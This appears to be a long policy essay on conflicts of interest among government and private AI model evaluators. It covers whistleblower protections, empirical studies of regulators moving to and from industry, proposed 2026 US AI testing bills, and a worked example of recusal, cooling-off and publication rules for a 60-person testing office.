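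Suppose a manager deletes a finding that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and an evaluator wants to report it. The law treats such a report very differently from a leak to a competitor or an investor, but the evaluator has to choose carefully whom to tell and how much to reveal.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids CAISI managers from punishing staff for certain disclosures. The evaluator must reasonably believe that the information shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The deleted finding would probably qualify. A complaint that CAISI should publish more reports might only be a policy disagreement, which the Act generally does not protect.

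An evaluator can report a concern to a manager, the department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff. They can also tell a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court protected an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security, because a regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so an evaluator who gave a reporter details of a developer's filters might lose that protection.

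Staff can disclose classified information to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and in some circumstances to Congress, but not to the press. The 1989 Act does not cover NSA staff, but separate laws protect them if they use approved channels, such as an inspector general or, after following a set procedure, the congressional intelligence committees.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a cover-up of one of these. A UK AISI evaluator can take such information to their employer or a minister. The Civil Service Code also lets them go to a nominated officer in their department and then to the Civil Service Commission.

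Going to the press is harder in Britain. The evaluator must normally have raised the matter with their employer first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. They must also act reasonably and not for personal gain.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 does not protect a disclosure if making it is a crime. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former MI5 officer charged under the Official Secrets Act could not defend himself by arguing that his disclosures were in the public interest. The Official Secrets Act may also cover a prompt that helps people commit crimes, so the evaluator should report that the prompt exists without giving it to a journalist. The 1998 Act does not cover GCHQ staff, who have to rely on internal channels.

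| What the evaluator does | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the deleted finding to a manager | Protected | Protected |
| Tells a journalist, without revealing classified information or trade secrets | Protected | Protected only if the stricter conditions are met |
| Gives a journalist the classified test results | Not protected, and probably a crime | Not protected, and a crime if the disclosure is damaging |
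| Tells an investor that the model failed | Not protected, and probably a crime | Not protected, and often a crime |

A nondisclosure agreement cannot remove whistleblower rights. American agencies must state in these agreements that whistleblower law still applies, and in Britain any term that prevents a protected disclosure is void. An access agreement that required evaluators to report every concern to the developer first would therefore not stop them from going to an inspector general or a minister.

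Legal protection for whistleblowers is less reassuring if the president can remove the officials who enforce it. In early 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and about 17 inspectors general. A CAISI evaluator who wanted to report political pressure on a test might reasonably doubt that these officials' replacements would be independent.

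## What studies show about conflicts of interest among regulators

Investigators caught the FDA chemist and the Goldman Sachs banker because both left evidence in trades, documents or phone records. An official who softens a finding to please a future employer may leave no evidence, and may not realise they are doing it. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the decisions and careers of hundreds or thousands of officials.

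### Two explanations for the same career

People often call the movement of staff between regulators and industry the "revolving door". One theory is that officials who want an industry job go easy on the companies that might offer them one. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. It can happen without an explicit deal, because officials may notice that their more agreeable colleagues get better jobs.

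The rival theory is that companies want to hire people who are good at the work. Ambitious officials then have a reason to work harder and perhaps to be tougher, since a government lawyer who wins difficult cases shows what they could do for a private client. Economists call this the "human capital" or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis. The same incentive can lead to bad regulation, because officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit if the rules are complicated.

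There is a similar disagreement about people who move from industry into government. They may sympathise with their old colleagues, or they may know better than anyone where a company's problems are likely to be.

Both theories predict that many officials will join the companies they regulate, so researchers need other data to tell them apart.

| What researchers can look at | If officials are seeking favour | If officials are displaying skill |
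|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a future employer, compared with similar companies | More lenient | Equally strict, or stricter |
| How accurate those decisions later prove to be | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Years in which companies are hiring heavily | More leniency | More effort |
| A new law that makes it harder to move | Stricter decisions | Less effort |

The most convincing studies compare the same official's decisions about different companies. It also helps if the agency assigns cases more or less at random. Otherwise, an official may look lenient only because they received the easy cases.

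### Why counting moves does not show bias

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public sources to track 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs from 2001 through 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 (27% of all the reviewers studied) later worked or consulted for the biopharmaceutical industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

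Bien and Prasad wrote that they were "concerned by these findings" (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). Prasad suggested that the prospect of an industry job might make reviewers more agreeable, but the study found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*.

A count of career moves cannot show whether anyone was biased. Suppose two reviewers join the same drug company. One approved a weak drug to please the company, and the other impressed it by finding a serious mistake in its trial data. Both add one to the count. The count leaves out a third reviewer who approved a weak drug in the hope of a job but never got one.

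The share of officials who move to industry also depends heavily on which officials and which jobs researchers count. Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter found that about a third of political appointees at the US health department between 2004 and 2020 left for industry. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of more than 15,000 senior officials and appointees under Presidents Bush and Obama, counted only those who became registered lobbyists, about 6.5% of the officials who left.

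Regulators may also change jobs less often than other people. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that about 9% of their sample moved between bank regulators and the private sector each year, counting moves in both directions. About 20% of comparable private-sector workers changed jobs each year.

Studies of payments have the same weakness as studies of job moves. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, Piller (2018) examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. Most of them later received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven more than $1 million.

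These payments matter because advisers cannot disclose money they have not yet been offered. But drug companies seek out leading specialists whether or not they advise the government, and MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* reports that some of these advisers already had ties to companies before the reviews. The finding would be much stronger if similar doctors who had never advised the FDA had received less.

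A parallel investigation by Science found that many FDA staff who had overseen drug approvals later worked for or advised the companies that had sought those approvals, Gizmodo reported. This pattern is closer to the worry about AI evaluators than a general move into industry, but it does not show that the staff had treated those companies leniently.

### Financial ties and advisers' votes

Members of the FDA's advisory committees declare their interests and then vote, so researchers can compare their interests with their votes. Genevieve Pham-Kanter made this comparison for 1,379 members and 15,739 votes between 1997 and 2011 in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014).

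Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, about 69% of the first group and 88% of the second would support it.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties. Their interests may have cancelled out, or companies may compete to hire the most respected experts, who are harder to sway.

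The study's main weakness is that members' financial ties were not randomly assigned. A doctor who already believes in a company's drug is more likely to join its advisory board, and would probably have voted for the drug even without that tie.

Later research found smaller effects. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, committee members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics had a stronger effect on their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) described research concluding that conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes.

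A biased member of an FDA advisory committee often doesn't change the result because the other members outvote them, and the FDA can ignore the committee's advice. An AI testing office may have only two or three people who understand a particular risk, so one biased adviser could have much more influence there.

The voting studies suggest that a testing office should ask which companies an adviser has ties to, as well as how much money is involved. A professor who advises only OpenAI may be a worse choice to assess an OpenAI model than one who has advised three developers.

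### Leniency towards future employers

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied about a million patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications for inventors. The firm's name appears on the front page of the correspondence, so examiners know which possible employer they are dealing with.

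Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The gap remained when the researchers compared each examiner's decisions about different firms. Easier applications are unlikely to explain it, because the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist team.

Several other findings point to favour-seeking:

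- Examiners were also more lenient to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring more examiners.
- Examiners who later left for law firms were more lenient to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the patent office were not.
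- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

None of this proves that any examiner made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against treating their results as a case for a cooling-off period, because it could discourage talented people from joining the patent office and give examiners less reason to work hard.

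Credit rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show a narrower bias. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' views of the same companies. It found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated ratings of the other companies they covered.

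### Toughness and accuracy as ways to get a job

SEC lawyers seem to benefit from being tough. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases filed between 1990 and 2007 over misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

DeHaan and colleagues measured how tough SEC lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms had slightly higher damages in their cases and did no differently on the other two measures. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work was associated with 28% higher damages than joining a typical firm.

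There were some signs of favour-seeking too. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when a lawyer was based in Washington or later joined a specialist firm with many former SEC staff.

The study's biggest gap is that it includes only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have persuaded colleagues not to bring a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but told The New York Times that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

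Lucca and colleagues reached a similar result for banking. They collected 34,064 online CVs of current and former bank regulators and compared their job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times, perhaps to learn rules that banks would later pay them to explain.

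This is fairly weak evidence about individual behaviour. More enforcement could make every former examiner more valuable, including one who had been lenient with a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects in the same group of people. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of complex financial products. She measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made those corrections, so the original analysts could not hide their mistakes.

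Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to join a prestigious investment bank. They also became more accurate when their chances of a banking job improved, which suggests they were working harder to get one. Generous ratings in general did not help an analyst get a job, but a bank was more likely to hire analysts who had rated its own deals generously.

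An official can build a reputation for good work and still make an exception for one company. If AI evaluators behave the same way, an office that checked only their average accuracy would miss the problem. It would have to compare each evaluator's findings about one developer with the same evaluator's findings about other developers.

Companies that hire former regulators may gain from their influence or their expertise. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. Investors might have expected the firms to gain influence. But according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), the firms also became less risky afterwards, which fits better with the former regulators bringing useful expertise.

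### People who arrive from industry

There is less research on officials who used to work in industry, although this is the more immediate question for testing offices that recruit from AI developers. In 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. A sample that small could easily miss a modest bias. The study also tested whether lawyers from private firms were lenient in general, not whether they favoured their old firms.

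Emery and Faccio describe two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission with conflicting findings. William Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners from the broadcasting industry were more likely to make decisions that favoured it. Jeffrey Cohen found in 1986 that their industry background mattered little. According to Lucca and colleagues, Cohen also found that commissioners who later took industry jobs voted more in the industry's favour during their last year in office.

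On this evidence, a testing office has more reason to worry about evaluators who are about to leave than about those who have just arrived from industry. But broadcasting commissioners did not usually have to judge systems that their own former teams had built, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a former member of Anthropic's safety team can fairly assess Anthropic's safeguards.

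### Whether cooling-off rules work

These incentives are hard to study in people who have already changed jobs, because a company may hire officials who sincerely agree with it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) instead examines people still in government, using payroll records covering 22 million federal employees and section 207's one-year contact ban for senior staff. Because the ban applies only above a certain salary, employees who may want industry jobs later have a reason to earn just below it.

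Many regulators seem to keep their salaries just below the level that triggers post-employment restrictions. In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just under this limit. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of regulators in these agencies accepted lower pay to stay under it, giving up about $6,400 a year on average. The SEC was exempt from the salary rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the limit only after the exemption ended.

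The exact numbers are uncertain. A draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues from three months earlier put the share at 31% and the pay cut at $11,000, but both drafts found that officials cared enough about future jobs to accept less pay.

After the rule began to apply at the SEC, lawyers above the salary limit increased their enforcement activity. This is some of the best evidence that restricting officials' future jobs can make them stricter. The finding does not necessarily contradict the earlier SEC study, because lawyers could have been tough in the cases they filed but still filed too few.

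Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies whose staff clustered below the limit issued fewer rules. That finding is harder to interpret because those agencies differ from others in many ways, and an agency that issues fewer rules is not necessarily lenient.

Congressional staff respond to salary thresholds in the same way. A 2007 law barred highly paid staff who became lobbyists from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that some staff kept their pay just below the level at which the ban applied. These staff were more likely to become lobbyists, according to the research summary site PoliSciData.

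A rule for AI evaluators should therefore depend on what they have seen rather than what they earn. Evaluators can avoid a ban based on pay by turning down a raise, but they cannot easily avoid seeing unreleased models if their job is to test them.

Evidence from American insurance regulators also supports restrictions on moving into industry. In a study described by Emery and Faccio, Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that 38% of state insurance commissioners joined the industry after leaving office. Those who did had been more lenient in overseeing insurers' finances, and laws that restricted such moves led to stricter oversight. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that other studies found restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners or state legislators.

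#### How long a ban should last

Emery and Faccio's study of the careers of 420,153 people in senior corporate jobs gives a rough idea of how long a former official stays useful to a company. After a company hired someone who had left a federal agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a government contract was 74% to 87% higher than it had been several years before the hire. The chance did not increase if the person had left more than two years before being hired.

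The companies may have hired these people because they already expected to do more business with the government, so the hires probably don't explain all of the increase. Still, the result suggests that contacts and inside knowledge lose much of their value within about two years. Technical secrets about AI models may go out of date faster, but an evaluator's friendships at a testing office could last just as long.

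#### The effect on recruitment

Researchers know less about how many good candidates a ban would put off. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model of officials' career choices to estimate the effects of different rules:

| Change to the one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| Abolish it | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.2% |

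These effects are tiny, partly because employees can avoid the restriction by staying below the salary limit. The restriction also only bans people from contacting an agency, so they can still take almost any job. A ban on working for any frontier developer would be a much bigger sacrifice for an AI researcher, so it would probably deter far more people than in the model.

Bank regulators already had trouble keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88% of people who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. Staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions could make retention worse unless the agencies also improve incentives such as pay.

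### How far the results apply to AI testing

AI testing offices are too small for anyone to repeat most of these studies there. Suppose evaluators gave models a simple pass or fail and were as biased towards future employers as the patent examiners were. Researchers would need roughly 470 judgements about future employers and another 470 about other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting that bias, according to a standard calculation. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Finding no bias in those results would be almost no evidence that its evaluators were unbiased.

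The patent results may also overstate how much one biased evaluator could do. Junior patent examiners make most of their decisions with little effective supervision, while AI evaluations usually involve a team and many automatically scored tasks. An evaluator would find it hard to change a score of 12 out of 20 without colleagues noticing, but could more easily stop trying to defeat a safeguard after two days instead of five, or describe a weakness as "moderate" instead of "serious".

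#### A small number of employers

Kempf expects that a broad ban on job moves would reduce analysts' effort more than a ban on joining only companies whose products they had recently rated. Under the narrower ban, an analyst could still join many other banks. But an evaluator who has tested models from all five developers with CAISI agreements could not join any of them. The narrower ban would work as intended only if evaluators specialised in one or two developers, which would also give them more time to form close ties there.

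Because so few companies might hire them, evaluators may also hesitate to offend any of them. The patent examiners were lenient to other firms they might have joined, as well as the firm that hired them. An AI evaluator might similarly be lenient to every developer, and comparing the evaluator's treatment of different developers would not reveal the leniency.

These studies measure favouritism and the value of former officials, not the risk of leaked secrets, so none of them settles whether a waiting period should cover a tested company's rivals.

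#### Large pay gaps

Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The gap between a government salary and a frontier developer's offer can be much larger, especially if the offer includes shares. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salaries clustered more below the salary limit in agencies that dealt with high-paying industries.

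The more a job at an AI company pays, the more it could encourage an evaluator both to spend weekends learning how to break a model's safeguards and to phrase the final report gently. Higher government pay would make those jobs less tempting, but no testing office could match the best offers.

#### Secret results

Credit ratings and SEC cases are public, so any potential employer can see who does good work. Many AI test results reach only the developer and a few officials. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model may impress OpenAI's safety team, but Anthropic may never hear about it. Secrecy therefore weakens the incentive to impress other employers with good work and makes the tested company's opinion more important.

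Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may be more tempted to soften the public account of a flaw than to hide it from the developer. A company that wants to fix its model has good reason to hire the person who found its flaws, so an evaluator might report a flaw fully to the company and then argue for a milder public version. A testing office could look for such softening by comparing evaluators' private findings with the reports they help to write.

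The office could also have evaluators with no ties to the developer rescore a random sample of tests without seeing the original conclusions. This would copy the feature of Moody's that made Kempf's study possible, and the office could look for bias before anyone left for a new job. A few dozen rescored tests would not reveal a small bias across the whole office, but they could catch a seriously misleading report.

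## Writing a rulebook for a testing office

Members of Congress proposed several AI testing laws in 2026. The two most detailed texts from that summer set conflict-of-interest rules for private evaluators but leave government evaluators' conduct mostly to existing law. A testing office that wants stricter rules for its own staff would have to write them itself.

### What the bills ask of private evaluators

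The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) proposed two outside checks on AI developers. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to see whether they follow their own published safety rules. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator to judge whether those rules are good enough.

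The July text of the bill includes these rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor and a developer cannot work together if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- A private evaluator gets a licence only if it shows that it is independent of the AI industry, and loses the licence if that changes. It must report its sources of funding and check its own staff and leaders.
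- The person responsible for each assessment must certify that the organisation has no conflicts.

The bill leaves the definition of "independent" to the Commerce Department. A private evaluator could own no AI shares and still depend on developers for all its income. Each developer would also choose its own evaluator, which would give the evaluator a reason to keep the client happy. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years, but the bill has no similar limit. It also sets no cooling-off period for private evaluators who want to join a developer, though the department could add one by regulation.

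Developers could make auditors read documents on company premises and forbid them to copy anything. For licensed evaluators, such restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and evaluators would have to describe any important limits on their access in their reports. Government offices could usefully adopt this reporting rule, because readers can't tell how reassuring a good result is without knowing what the evaluators were unable to check.

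The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews. That standard is easy to beat, because in an internal review the company judges its own product.

Developers may hire auditors before Congress passes any of these rules. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that they had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. No federal licensing scheme yet exists to check whether those auditors are independent.

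Private evaluators have also started writing their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard on independence, access and transparency. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour disclosing and managing conflicts over excluding everyone who has one. That is practical in such a small field, but disclosure alone does little, because readers who learn that an evaluator used to work at OpenAI still don't know whether the evaluator was too lenient.

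### What the bills ask of government staff

The only rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act on how government staff handle secrets would let only people with a specific need to know read developers' reports on safety incidents and catastrophic risks. The text has no clause on staff's shares, recusal or later jobs, so sections 207 and 208 of Title 18 would continue to apply.

| Subject | Private evaluators | Government staff |
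|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Banned between auditor and developer; regulations would cover licensed evaluators | No clause |
| Past work in the industry | Licensed evaluators must show independence, which regulations would define | No clause |
| Secrecy | Developers can impose restrictions | Need-to-know access to certain reports |
| Later jobs | No clause, though regulations could add one | No clause |

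The bill would also make government tests more consequential. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order. If that included secret test questions, the testing office would need to replace them. The developer would also have a strong reason to find out whether any evaluators used to work for a rival.

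Licensing would create another conflict of interest, because an official who licenses private evaluators might hope to work for one of them. The bill requires an annual study of whether private evaluators are independent of AI companies, but the study would not have to cover the evaluators' ties to the officials who license them.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would give developers much stronger secrecy. Information that a company gave CAISI would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI could publish it only with the company's consent. No American government body could use the information to regulate the activity it described.

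This would ease developers' fear that a voluntary test could lead to export controls. But the clause has no exception for emergencies, so officials might be unable to act on a warning from the company itself. The clause also covers only information that the company shared or provided, so it might not protect a score that CAISI's own evaluators produced. The existing exemption for trade secrets might not protect such a score either.

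The draft also covers "temporary fellows", meaning contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees. They would have to certify that they will not perform an "inherently governmental function". Existing law generally does not count gathering information or giving advice as such a function, so a fellow could probably run a test but not decide what the government should do about the result. Each year the agency's inspector general would report who was paying the fellows.

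The section of the draft that sets up CAISI has no rules on its staff's shares, recusal or later jobs, but other parts of that section would affect their incentives:

- CAISI could receive $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget, and pay specialists up to the vice president's salary. Better pay would make jobs at developers a little less tempting.
- It could charge fees to large developers, which would make it partly dependent on the companies it tests.
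- It would close after three years unless Congress renewed it, so everyone it hired would soon have to think about their next job.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants an independent audit of the most advanced models before release, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Her framework has no legislative text yet, so any binding rules on evaluators' conduct would have to come later. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private evaluators might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Government evaluators would then hold many of the most dangerous results, which is an argument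 for vetting those evaluators more strictly.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to their models and facilities. It cites the oversight of banks and nuclear power plants as precedents, but does not address the examiners' conflicts of interest, confidentiality or later jobs. The omission is surprising because bank examiners have such rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most.

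Newer bills would give the government still more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. Evaluators would then have much the same influence as drug reviewers, so it would be hard to justify lighter conflict-of-interest rules for them.

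### An office with 60 evaluators

Suppose a testing office has 60 evaluators. Half of them came from five developers, six from each, and the office hired two people from each developer every year for the past three years.

Four of the 60 can run a specialised test, such as one for an obscure biological risk. Two of these specialists came from the same developer, one six months ago and the other 18 months ago. The table shows who could test that developer's next model, depending on how long the office keeps people away from their former employer's models.

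| Length of recusal | Evaluators available | Former employees of the developer among them | Specialists available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| One year | 58 | 4 | 3 |
| Two years | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| More than three years | 54 | 0 | 2 |

For an ordinary test, even the longest recusal removes only a tenth of the staff. Recusals affect the specialised test much more. Suppose it needs two people, and each specialist is unavailable 15% of the time because of holidays, illness or other work. The office could staff the test about 99% of the time with all four specialists, 94% with three and 72% with two. A two-year recusal would leave only two, so the office would lack the staff for the test on more than a quarter of days. This is a serious problem if the developer gives the office access for only a week.

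Extending the recusal to rival developers' models would disqualify far more staff. A one-year rule would then exclude all ten people hired from developers in the past year, leaving 50 for any test. A two-year rule would leave 40, and a rule of more than three years would leave the 30 who had never worked for a developer. If the other two specialists came from a second developer, the longest rule would leave nobody to run the specialised test on any of the five developers' models.

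### Five rules for the office

The office could adopt the following rules together. Each has a cost, and the last column gives an early sign that it isn't working.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in developers whose models the office tests | Evaluators cannot profit from a result | Some good candidates refuse to sell | Evaluators still own the shares a year after joining |
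| One-year recusal from a former employer's models | Keeps people away while their ties are strongest | The office loses recent inside knowledge | The same specialists keep getting exemptions |
| Six-month paid wait before joining a developer | Some secrets go out of date | The office pays people who are not testing | A developer hires an evaluator, and its next model does unusually well on old secret questions |
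| Publication without the developer's approval | The public learns about bad results | A developer may withhold its next model | Bad results take longer to publish than good ones |
| An independent ethics officer | Nobody who needs a test finished decides who may run it | Salary and possible delays | The officer never refuses an exemption |

#### Shares

A share ban could leave the office with more evaluators free to test models. If all 30 people from developers kept their shares, section 208 could make their one-year recusals indefinite. If an ethics official also applied section 208 to rivals' models, only the other 30 evaluators could test any of the five developers' models.

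Even a share-ownership ban limited to developers with access agreements would need an exception for staff who want to sell but can't. Someone with unlisted OpenAI shares could have 90 days from their first real chance to sell, and would stay out of affected tests until they sold.

It is hard to predict how many candidates the ban would put off. The office should record why people turn down its offers, because managers may otherwise blame government salaries for refusals caused by the ban.

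#### Recusal

A one-year recusal is a sensible default because it removes only two of the 60 people from an ordinary test. People who designed a developer's safeguards should not judge those safeguards while the developer still uses them.

The office could reduce recusals further by assigning each evaluator to two of the five developers. Each developer's secrets would then reach 24 evaluators instead of 60. Managers could assign new arrivals to companies they had never worked for, so nobody would need to be recused from ordinary tests. But evaluators would know fewer models and might become too friendly with the companies they tested, so the office should reassign them to different developers every year or two.

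An office with four specialists cannot divide them among five developers in this way. Hiring one more person from a university would help it more than adjusting the length of the recusal. If recusal left only two specialists, the office could run the test on 72% of days, and the new hire would raise that to 94%.

#### Paid waiting periods

Studies of other regulators found clearer evidence of favouritism towards future employers than towards past ones. If money is short, the office should therefore prioritise paying for waiting periods over lengthening recusals.

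If five evaluators leave for developers each year and each earns £130,000, paying each of them for six months would cost £325,000 a year, or about 4% of what the office spends on its 60 evaluators. At any time, the office would be paying two or three people who were not testing unreleased models.

Someone who has tested only released models may not need to wait, but a tester who has just seen the training methods of two rival developers might need the full six months, even if they have never tested the new employer's models.

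The warning sign in the table is only a reason to investigate. A model could do well on old questions because it had improved or because the questions had leaked some other way.

#### Publication rights

The FRONTIER Act's rules on redactions are a useful starting point. The public version of a licensed evaluator's report could leave out information only for specific reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would have to describe what was left out and why. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, the Commerce Department would review it within 30 days.

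The bill lets the developer publish the report about itself, but a government office should publish its own reports. It should give the developer about a week to check them for trade secrets and let someone outside the test team settle disagreements. A 30-day review would be too slow for customers deciding whether to use a new model.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would give companies a veto over anything they supplied. A veto is reasonable for a training method but not for a model's name, which readers need in order to understand a result.

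A developer could respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model. That would leave the 60-person office testing four developers instead of five. The office can't prevent this without legal powers, but it could regularly publish a list of which major models it tested before release and which it didn't. Customers and journalists could then ask the developer why its model wasn't tested.

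#### An independent ethics officer

The ethics officer who decides whether a specialist's conflict of interest matters should work outside the testing office and report to someone who is not responsible for finishing tests on time. A director with only two other specialists available and five days to finish a test would have a reason to overlook the third's conflict.

To avoid delays, the officer should make most decisions when evaluators join. In the 60-person office, the 30 people who came from developers would each need a decision about their former employer, and some of the others would need one about a spouse's job or shares. After that, the officer would mainly handle about ten recruits from developers a year and changes such as a new investment or job offer. The job could be part-time, but someone would have to be available at short notice during a test.

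The officer should record the reasons for every exemption and publish how many people asked for one and how many received one. A year without refusals could mean that evaluators asked only when they had a good case. Several such years, with the same specialists getting exemptions each time, would suggest that the office was putting its deadlines ahead of its rules.

In the United States, the president could still dismiss the officer or the officer's superior, as happened to many inspectors general in 2025. Published figures would not prevent that but would help outsiders notice if exemptions became much more common afterwards.
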